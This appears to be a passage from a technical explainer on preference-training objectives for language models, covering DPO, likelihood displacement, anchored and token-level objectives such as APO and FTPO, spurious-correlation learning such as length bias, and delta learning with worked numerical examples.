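Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of the output's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, and it scores a text by how much more likely it has become to generate that text. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) derives the same loss as a special case of the InfoNCE form, with two outputs, one of them labelled best.

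Training needs the preference pairs and the frozen reference model. At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update has one term that raises the log-probability of the chosen output and one that lowers that of the rejected output, both multiplied by β and by the weight σ(−margin). This weight comes from the Bradley-Terry loss and is close to zero once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

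Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the human ones about 61 per cent of the time, and those of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, 57 per cent. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers changed the prompt to ask about conciseness.

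A log-ratio between two models can also steer writing without any training. Contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one during generation and favours tokens that are much more probable under the strong model. After "Revenue depends on", both models might give "many" a probability of 0.40, while the strong model gives "order" 0.30 and the weak one 0.10. "Many" then scores ln(0.40/0.40) = 0, and "order" scores ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 1.10. The method considers only tokens that are reasonably probable under the strong model, since otherwise a token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 would outscore both. It favours whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, which may be knowledge of retail accounts or a polished register that the weak model never learned.

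### When the chosen output also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, the three cases below all have a margin of 1.0, so they have the same loss of 0.31.

| What happens | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Chosen text, compared with before | Rejected text, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | +12 | +2 | about 163,000 times as likely | 7.4 times as likely |
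| They separate | +5 | −5 | 148 times as likely | 0.007 times as likely |
| Both fall | −2 | −12 | 0.14 times as likely | 0.000006 times as likely |

The bottom row shows likelihood displacement, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses formally. The implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. A developer watching the loss would see successful training, but the model has become about seven times less likely to write the answer the labeller preferred.

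These figures apply to whole texts, and the change per token is much smaller. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −2 means that each token has become about 1 per cent less probable on average. But training should have made the chosen answer more probable, not less. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so the probability that the two answers lose goes to texts outside the pair. In the shop example, the model would become less likely to write either the padded answer or the calculation, and more likely to write something no annotator has read.

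*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, even though its gradient contains a term that raises that answer's probability. For any text, one direction of change in the model's parameters raises the text's log-probability fastest. Two answers to the same question usually have similar directions, perhaps because they share vocabulary, grammar and subject. A step that makes the rejected answer less likely therefore usually makes the chosen one less likely too.

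Let g_c and g_r be the lengths of the gradients for the chosen and the rejected text, and let ρ be the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If an objective weights the two movements by w_c and w_r, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

chosen: w_c · g_c² − w_r · ρ · g_c · g_r

rejected: w_c · ρ · g_c · g_r − w_r · g_r²

In DPO, w_c and w_r are always equal. If both are 1, g_c = 1, g_r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.8, the log-probability of the chosen text changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and that of the rejected text at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The margin grows at a rate of 0.85 while both texts become less likely.

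For training to make the rejected text less likely without also making the chosen text less likely, the ratio w_c/w_r must lie between ρ · g_r/g_c and g_r/(ρ · g_c). In this example, the range is 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's fixed ratio of 1 is too low. Above the range, both texts would become more likely. Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as ρ approaches 1 and vanishes when the two gradients point in the same direction. This complicates the case for hard negatives, because two texts that differ in only a few words will often have nearly parallel gradients. The pairs that isolate substance best may therefore leave an objective little room to make one text more likely and the other less likely.

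Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which measures the two gradient lengths during training and moves the ratio of the weights to the middle of the band, g_r/g_c (1.5 in the example). The correction works with many existing objectives and adds little computing time. In their experiments, it usually kept the chosen text's probability from falling while the rejected text's probability fell.

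Calibration helped most when training without it had gone badly. It raised the average score of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4 across six benchmarks. Without calibration, that model scored 22.7 on ARC, a science quiz with mostly four options per question, and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so the training run had evidently broken the model. Five other objectives scored about 36 on Mistral-7B without calibration and gained at most 0.4 points from it. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.5 points. Calibration looks like a useful safeguard against failed runs, but there is little evidence that it improves sound ones. None of these benchmarks measures how hollow a model's free-form answers are.

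### Choosing whether the chosen output should rise

Keeping the chosen text's probability up is desirable only if the text is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the chosen outputs deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. A model that already writes at a 9 would get worse by imitating the chosen outputs. The preference label doesn't show whether the chosen output is better than what the model already writes.

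Their answer is anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of objectives that specify which way each text's probability should move. Writing r for the implicit reward that DPO uses, the two main versions are:

APO-zero: loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

APO-down: loss = σ(r(chosen)) − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

APO-zero has a separate term for each text. One pushes the chosen text's probability above its starting value, and the other pushes the rejected text's below. The strength of each push is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is greatest when r is zero and shrinks as the text's probability moves away from its starting value. APO-down lowers the probability of both texts, but lowers the rejected text's more. At the start, its two pushes on the chosen text cancel, so only the rejected text receives a direct push. Once a gap has opened between the two texts, the net push on the chosen text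 is also downward.

The separate terms don't remove the coupling that Chen and colleagues describe, because any change to one text's probability still affects the other's. APO-zero's two pushes start out equal, like DPO's. When the log-ratios have reached −2 for the chosen text and −12 for the rejected one, the pushes are 0.247 and 0.178, a ratio of 1.39. That is within the band of 1.2 to 1.875 from the example above. If the gradients stayed the same, the chosen text's probability would fall at first and later start to rise under APO-zero, but it would keep falling under DPO.

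D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each objective for 18 passes through the data and tested it after each pass on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best improvement, in percentage points, on the June 2024 version of the benchmark.

| Source of the chosen outputs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, about 80 per cent of the time weaker than Llama | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
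| Llama itself, the better of two attempts | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, revising Llama's own answer | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |

The pattern fits the theory. APO-down did best when the chosen outputs were mostly worse than what the model could write, and APO-zero did best when they were better. Under DPO, the probability of the chosen outputs rose and then fell during training, and DPO was not the best objective on any dataset.

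The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the same benchmark that measured the improvement. On the August 2024 version of the benchmark, APO-zero's lead over DPO on the revised answers shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9, although its average over all checkpoints was still 1.6 points higher. On a fourth dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen outputs beat all contrastive objectives.

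To choose between APO-zero and APO-down for hollow output, someone has to judge whether the better text is good enough to imitate, and most datasets do not include that judgement. If both answers to the shop owner are padded and one is just tidier, APO-zero trains the model to write tidier padding, while APO-down makes both answers less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model's scores to help choose the version for each pair. That would bring back the weaknesses of the reward model, which may itself give padding a high score.

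Other objectives limit how far the probabilities can move. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) scores each text separately. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that NCA's loss for the chosen text is lowest when the implicit reward is ln 2. With β = 0.1, the text is then 1,024 times as likely as it was before training, and if it becomes more likely than that, the objective lowers its probability. *SLIME* (2026) adds a term that rewards the chosen text's log-probability directly and another that penalises extremely low probabilities for tokens in the rejected text. The second term is useful because rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct. The padded shop answer, for example, has sound grammar and a true statement about revenue, which a model shouldn't unlearn along with the padding.

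### Removing over-used phrases one token at a time

All these objectives treat a text as a whole, even when the fault is a single phrase. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) instead works on individual tokens. It uses "slop" to mean repetitive wording that readers recognise as machine-made. *On Slop* distinguishes this register from bad thought.

The method first identifies the phrases a model overuses. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit. They then divided the frequency of each word, word pair and three-word sequence by its frequency in human text, which came from a word-frequency database, Reddit stories and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. In the output of Google's Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent as in the human text, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with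 common words removed) was about 1,200 times as frequent. The overused phrases differed between model families, so each model needs its own list.

A program called the Antislop Sampler then monitors the model's output. When a listed phrase appears in full, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and resamples. Waiting for the full phrase avoids blocking unlisted words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, forbidding "cat" would also block every other word that begins with that token.

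The new probability is the old one multiplied by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model gives "tapestry", a listed word, a probability of 0.99. With s = 0.2, the program multiplies this by 0.01, which leaves 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the leading one, so it excludes "mural" and the model still writes "tapestry". This lets the model use a listed word when there is no good alternative. The main drawback is speed, because going back to rewrite text reduced the number of tokens per second by 69 per cent with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96 per cent with 8,000.

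To avoid this problem, Paech and colleagues train the model on the sampler's corrections. Each time the sampler returns to an earlier token, it produces a training example that needs no human labeling. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", the example consists of the text so far, "Elara" as the rejected token, and a set of plausible alternatives such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as the chosen tokens. This reverses the arrangement in InfoNCE by comparing several good options with one bad one.

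The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), has a loss with three parts. The preference part compares the logit of each chosen token with that of the rejected token. With Δ as the chosen logit minus the rejected one and m as a target margin, it is:

preference loss = weighted average of ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)) over the chosen tokens

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the margin shifted by m, so a chosen token has to lead the rejected token by a clear distance before its loss becomes small. Each chosen token has a weight of 1 while it is level with the rejected token or behind it. The weight then falls steadily as the lead grows, and when the lead reaches m (2 by default), the weight is 0 and the token stops contributing to the preference loss.

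The other two parts keep the model close to the reference. One penalises the squared change in the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, but only beyond a permitted range. The other penalises any change in the logits of the remaining vocabulary. Paech and colleagues apply these penalties to logits because one token's logit can change without affecting the others, whereas a change in its probability forces all the other probabilities to change.

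Removing these safeguards lowered writing quality, as scored by a model. In one test, training with the default settings removed 85 per cent of the listed phrases. Without the switch-off at the target margin, it removed 98 per cent, but the quality score fell from about 68 to 20 and the output collapsed into single repeated words. Without the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits, the score fell to 40.

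The main comparison used either FTPO or DPO to train Gemma-3-12B on the same single-token pairs. GPT-5 scored the shorter pieces of writing, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. The diversity figure measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the model before this training set at 100.

| Training | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity | MMLU (knowledge test) |
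|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 |

FTPO did less damage than DPO, but the abstract of *Antislop* slightly overstates the results when it claims a 90 per cent reduction with performance maintained or improved. For Gemma, the run with 2,000 phrases removed more than 90 per cent of them but scored three points lower on the knowledge test and nearly four points lower on long stories. The run with 8,000 phrases maintained performance but removed only 83 per cent. On Llama-3.3-70B, Paech and colleagues had to restrict training to the model's final layer to prevent repetition, and the training removed only 66 per cent of the phrases.

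DPO was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Both methods were run until the model ranked 85 per cent of the pairs correctly, but DPO began to do serious damage at about 40 per cent. A higher β reduced the damage but also removed fewer phrases. The experiment therefore shows that DPO works poorly for training a model away from the tokens it is most likely to produce, which is harder than what most preference datasets require.

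FTPO removes phrases but does not by itself add substance. The sampler selects alternatives that are probable and coherent, so nothing in the training examples indicates that "Freya" makes a better story than "Elara". Applied to business reports, the same procedure would teach a model to replace "data-driven" with "evidence-based" in a paragraph that still had no analysis of the March figures. The quality scores in the table fit this account, since even the run that removed 92 per cent of the phrases raised writing quality by only about one point.

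## Why a model can learn the wrong distinction

Bradley-Terry, InfoNCE and DPO weight their examples differently, but all three depend only on differences between scores. Features that the two texts in a preference pair share therefore cancel out, and the model can use any remaining difference to help predict the label. For example, the two answers to the shop owner teach a model nothing about grammar or topic, but their difference in length fits the label as well as the calculation does.

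Over many pairs, the model learns to weight each difference by how well it predicts the label and how much it overlaps with the other differences. An example with two features shows how the model can come to rely on a shortcut even when every label is correct.

### When length predicts better than substance

Suppose that in each pair, one text shows a sign of substance, such as a calculation that uses the figures in the question, and one text, possibly the same one, is longer. The text with the sign is the better one in 70 per cent of pairs, and the longer text is the better one in 80 per cent. The two features are independent given the label, so the better text is equally likely to have the sign whether or not it is longer. The sign is only 70 per cent reliable because a calculation can be wrong or irrelevant, and this judge can't check.

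If one text has both the sign and the greater length, the odds that it is the better one are (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2), or about 9.3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the judge's two weights:

weight on the sign of substance = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

weight on length = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

No other weights give a lower Bradley-Terry loss, because these make the predicted probability equal the true frequency in every kind of pair.

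| What the better text has | Share of pairs | Margin | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of substance and the greater length | 56% | 2.23 | Right |
| Only the greater length | 24% | 0.54 | Right |
| Only the sign of substance | 14% | −0.54 | Wrong |
| Neither | 6% | −2.23 | Wrong |

Length decides every pair because its weight, 1.39, is larger than the 0.85 for the sign of substance. The sign of substance affects only the judge's confidence, which is 90 per cent when the two features agree and 63 per cent when they conflict. The judge is right in 80 per cent of pairs.

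Suppose the judge then scores texts whose length is unrelated to their quality. It still picks the longer text every time, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while a judge that used only the sign of substance would be right 70 per cent of the time. Its loss rises to 0.80, worse than the 0.69 of a judge that gives every pair even odds, because its confident verdicts are now often wrong.

A developer would normally compare the two judges on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs but were not used in training. The length-driven judge scores 80 per cent on these and the other judge scores 70, so a developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the wrong judge. A larger held-out set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

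The judge's reliance on length is statistically sound, because length in the training data carries information about quality that the sign of substance misses. If the sign of substance were right in 85 per cent of pairs, its weight would be ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the judge would follow that sign in every pair. Accuracy would then be 85 per cent whether or not length remained informative. However, such a reliable sign is hard to find for hollow outputs.

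### Two routes to a spurious weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a 2026 ICML paper by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, gives a general theory of this problem. It analyses DPO for a log-linear model. Each output has a list of numerical features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant for the prompt. Training can change the weights but not the features. The DPO margin is then β times a weighted sum of the feature differences between the preferred and rejected outputs, where each weight is the change from the reference model's weight. Setting β to 1 and the reference weights to zero gives an ordinary Bradley-Terry judge, so the results also apply to reward models.

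The theory also assumes that features are either core or spurious, and that changing a spurious feature while holding the core ones fixed would not change people's preferences. This is generous to the labellers, since it means they never prefer an answer just because it is long. The other assumption is that margins stay small, so a straight line can approximate the sigmoid. The error is less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and less than 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2.

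Every pair counts equally at the start of training, so the first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected texts. If chosen texts are longer on average, the first step increases the weight on length. Later steps may or may not undo that increase.

To answer it, Moya and colleagues solve for the point at which the average push on every weight is zero. With one core feature, substance, and one spurious feature, length, their solution reduces to:

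weight on length = (2/β) · (C·m_s − K·m_c) / (C·S − K²)

m_c is how much more substance the chosen text has on average, and m_s is how much longer it is on average. C and S are the mean squared differences in substance and length. K is the mean product of the two differences, which is positive when the text with more substance also tends to be longer. The table uses invented values, with C = S = 1 and m_c = 0.4, and gives the weights in multiples of 2/β.

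| Case | K | m_s | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Leakage only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Both, cancelling exactly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |

Mean spurious bias is the simpler mechanism. Chosen texts are longer on average, so length helps predict the label and keeps a positive weight, even if length and substance are otherwise unrelated.

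Correlation leakage can occur even when chosen and rejected texts have the same average length. In the second row, chosen texts tend to be longer than rejected ones when their lead in substance is large and shorter when it is small, so the average difference in length is zero. When margins are small, minimising the loss amounts to bringing every pair's margin as close as possible to 2. A negative weight on length helps because it lowers the margin for pairs with a large lead in substance and raises it for pairs with a small one. The model therefore learns to score long answers lower, even though the labellers had no preference against them.

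### Unlimited data, correct labels and an important exception

The formula contains only averages over the whole source of training pairs, so it gives the weight that training on infinitely many pairs would produce. A larger sample only brings the learned weight closer to that value.

Correct labels don't guarantee a weight of zero either, because m_s depends on which texts the developer compares. If people who understand retail accounts also tend to write longer answers, a labeller who never makes a mistake will still choose longer answers on average. Such a labeller could also have produced the 70 and 80 per cent in the earlier example.

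The theorem holds only "generically", here meaning for all training distributions except those in which the two mechanisms cancel exactly, as in the last row of the table. Mathematically, such distributions are a vanishingly small fraction of the possible ones, but a very natural assumption about how labels arise implies exact cancellation.

Suppose people choose between texts according to a Bradley-Terry model in which only core features count, and the trained model can read those features directly. Chosen texts will then be longer only to the extent that length correlates with substance. For small differences, m_s then equals K·m_c/C, and the weight on length is zero. This is a case of the standard statistical result that logistic regression recovers the true weights if it has the right features and enough data.

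Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with labels of this kind. The spurious weight overshot its predicted value and then drifted down, but it was still above that value when training ended. So correlation with substance isn't enough to give a feature a lasting weight. Something else has to go wrong, such as training that stops early, labellers who like length for its own sake, or core features that the model detects only imperfectly.

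The problem in the 70 and 80 per cent example arises because the model detects the core features imperfectly, and this is probably the most common cause with hollow output. A model that can't tell a sound analysis from a merely plausible one can't directly detect the feature that determined the label, so anything that correlates with sound analysis becomes useful evidence.

For that example, with β equal to 1, the formula gives weights of 0.54 for the sign of substance and 1.07 for length. The exact values are 0.85 and 1.39. The approximation gets the order right but makes both weights too small, since some of the margins are well above 1. Moya and colleagues also found that the simple formula underestimated the spurious weights in their simulations with large margins. Correcting for the flattening of the sigmoid restored the formula's match with the simulations.

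### What happens when the correlation breaks

A spurious weight does no harm while length goes with quality in new texts just as it did in training. If the core features behave as before, the change in the average log-probability that the model gives to the better text is approximately:

(β/2) · (weight on length) · (new m_s − old m_s)

In the third row of the table, the average margin is 0.35, of which length contributes 0.08. If better texts stop being longer on average, that contribution disappears and the margin falls to 0.27. If they become shorter by the amount they used to be longer, the contribution changes sign and the margin falls to 0.19. By the same formula, the model can also improve if length becomes a better guide than it was in training.

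When length becomes uninformative, it adds nothing to the margin on average, but it still raises some scores and lowers others. This noise can reverse the verdict on individual pairs, so the average understates the damage. This is why the judge in the earlier example fell to 50 per cent instead of the 70 per cent it would have reached by ignoring length.

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on new texts into two parts. The estimation term reflects the limited number of training pairs. Their bound on it shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many pairs would halve the bound. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the new one. They call this term irreducible in the sense that more pairs from the same source leave it unchanged, but different data can reduce it. Their remedy is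 to add ties to the training set.

In one of their examples, the correct solutions in the training data are mostly verbose, so a model learns to favour verbose code. Beginners also write verbose code, but it is often wrong, so the model may prefer incorrect solutions when it scores beginners' work.

The outputs a reward model scores can shift even if its users don't change. If a language model trained on those scores learns to write long responses whether or not the extra text adds substance, length no longer predicts substance.

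### Networks that form their own features

The log-linear model leaves out much of what a language model does. Its features are fixed, whereas training can change how a network represents a text and may create a new feature for sound analysis. A weighted sum also can't express a rule such as "length is good if the extra words cover another case". The lawyers who judged the work products in *JudgmentBench* may have applied that sort of rule, which makes it hard to classify length as a core or spurious feature, and the theory depends on that distinction.

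Moya and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks. In one experiment, they generated a hidden quality score, derived core and spurious features from it, and used a fixed random network to scramble the features together. They then trained a second network on preference pairs, giving it only the scrambled numbers. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with true quality than on pairs where they conflicted. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, accuracy was about 25 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. It stayed at roughly that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

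The experiment's design strongly favored the shortcut. The noise in the core features had a standard deviation of 1.0, while the strongest spurious feature followed quality closely, with noise of only 0.15. The experiment is good evidence that more data doesn't remove this kind of shortcut from a network, but it gives little evidence about how often real preference data contain one so strong.

In the other experiment, the researchers used DPO to train a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determined which hotel was better, so the labels contained no human error. The descriptions also mentioned irrelevant details such as lobby size, number of employees and building age. In the training data, these details were a direct function of the hotel's quality, so better hotels always had larger lobbies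 and more staff.

| Irrelevant details in the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow quality, as in training | 92% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74% |
| Follow quality in reverse | 64% |

The model's score fell by 28 percentage points when the details pointed to the wrong answer. But a model that relied on them alone would have scored close to zero in that test, so this one had also learned something about price and distance. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is synthetic and that tests on natural preference data are still needed. The model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might combine the relevant facts more reliably.

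### Which of two perfect predictors a model learns

In the example with length, the model learned the shortcut because that feature predicted the labels better. Sometimes two features predict the labels equally well because they always occur together. The theory excludes this case because C·S − K² is then zero and the formula has no unique solution. Many weightings fit the data perfectly, so something other than accuracy determines which one the model learns.

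A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes experiments on such cases. In one, a language model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language and ignored whether the text was code. The project repeated this test with 663 pairs of features drawn from a list of 37, mostly using Qwen3-1.7B, another small model.

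The winning features followed a consistent ranking. The project gave each feature a single strength rating, much like a chess rating. For 92.4 per cent of pairs not used to calculate the ratings, the difference between the two ratings correctly predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would follow. Features that mark the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest.

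Lying is the closest of these to hollow output, because recognising it requires checking the content. In one test, the training data paired an emotional tone with false statements and a flat tone with true ones. The model then classed a flat passage with the flat, true texts, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false, including the claim that underground clockwork engines installed in 1812 cause the tides. Making the lies more blatant shifted the classifications of fine-tuned models somewhat, but usually too little to overcome a large difference in strength.

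Most of these experiments trained classifiers. In a smaller set with 21 features, reward models followed the same ranking, and DPO favored the same features as ordinary fine-tuning when one feature was clearly stronger than the other. If this holds more widely, a model trained on a dataset in which the substantive texts also have a distinctive style will mostly learn the style, whichever objective the developer uses.

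These results call for caution. An AI research system did much of the work. The post's human writer thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 per cent chance of being right. When two features were similarly strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one dominated. All the safety-related features also became stronger in fine-tuning with a 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness most of all. Larger models may therefore learn from content more easily, although the lying feature strengthened much less than harmfulness did.

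### Cases where preference training resisted

Preference training doesn't always learn a spurious cue. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh et al. (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on good outputs, DPO, and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. They tested these methods on mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints, and questions about a supplied document. They set the degree of spurious correlation in the training data at either 10 or 90 per cent and used two kinds of flaw, feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness (training data that cover too small a range of cases).

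Models often, but not always, did worse at 90 per cent than at 10 per cent. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning performed better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts that the spurious feature will get some weight but not that it will outweigh the core features. Mathematics may be a favourable case because a wrong step or answer is relatively clear evidence about quality. In the two-feature example, a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a sign of correctness that is right 97 per cent of the time gets 3.48, so the sign of correctness determines the result whenever the two conflict.

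The subtraction in the DPO loss may also help. If the chosen and rejected solutions to a problem contain the same irrelevant phrase, the phrase cancels and the model learns nothing about it from that pair. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the good solution, so it trains the model to reproduce the phrase along with the reasoning. DPO loses this advantage when the phrase is more common in the chosen solutions than in the rejected ones, or the reverse.

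A business report is more like the context-heavy tasks than like a maths problem. Two reports on the same question usually differ in dozens of ways, and few of their claims can be checked as quickly as a sum. DPO's robustness in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would learn to prefer the shop owner's calculation for the right reason.

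## Pairs labelled by where the text came from

Annotators struggle to compare two business reports, and the experts who can do it need a long time. The quickest alternative is to label each pair by where the answers came from, without reading them. A developer can send the shop owner's question to a large model and a small one, then mark the large model's answer as chosen because large models usually write better answers. A developer who dislikes machine-sounding text can pair a person's answer with a model's and mark the person's as chosen.

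Labelling pairs by source always marks the favoured author's text as better, even when the other answer is better. If that author has distinctive habits, those habits may predict the label better than quality does.

### Learning from two weak models

The best-known case for these labels is *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two texts (the delta) even when both are worse than what it already writes.

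The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to 5.9.

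DPO had taught the model a direction in which to change its outputs, rather than a target to match. This helps if the direction is towards higher quality. But if the stronger source model just happens to use one more heading than the weaker one, training can push that habit far beyond anything in the data.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining. Its preference data came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, so model size was the only label.

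| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

GPT-4o relabelled the pairs and agreed with the cheaper, size-based labels 80.5 per cent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, similar to the average from training on the size-based labels.

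Two details make the result a little less striking. AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by an automatic judge, accounts for about 35 per cent of the total gain. The 3B source model was no better on average than the model being trained (57.5 against 57.2) but was far better at mathematics, with 63.1 on MATH, so the improvement there may be ordinary learning from a stronger source. A cleaner example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the model being trained scored 76.0 before training. Training it to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's answers to those of the 1B version raised its score to 81.5.

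Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. Both the chosen and rejected texts became less likely during those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both texts are better than what the trained model can write.

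### When the difference points the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for simple classifiers. They represent each classifier as an arrow, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that arrow and the correct one. A student with 80 per cent accuracy is 36 degrees off, and two teachers with 70 and 60 per cent accuracy are 54 and 72 degrees off.

Preference training moves the student along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's arrow. This difference always points partly towards the correct arrow, because the better teacher is closer to it. It also points partly sideways, because of the teachers' errors. Write α for the cosine of each angle, with subscripts c and r for the teachers behind the chosen and rejected labels and 0 for the student. Training helps if:

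(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) > α_0 · overlap

The overlap measures how closely the sideways part aligns with the student's existing error. In the example, the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10, so training helps if the overlap is below about 0.12. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

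The proof draws the teachers at random, subject to their accuracy. Real source models have systematic habits that many language models share. The overlap could be large, for example, when a model that already overuses headings is trained on pairs whose stronger source also overuses them.

### Olmo 3 and the contents of the gap

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reasoning traces for 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The 7B development model initially averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it further to imitate the chosen traces lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Most of the gain was in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning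 traces, the developers combined such pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

Training on the same kind of data can fail for reasons unrelated to its contents. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run on Olmo 3's pairs that made a model less accurate. The model routes each token through a few of its many specialised parts, and a mechanism for balancing work between them had disrupted the routing. With that mechanism turned off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

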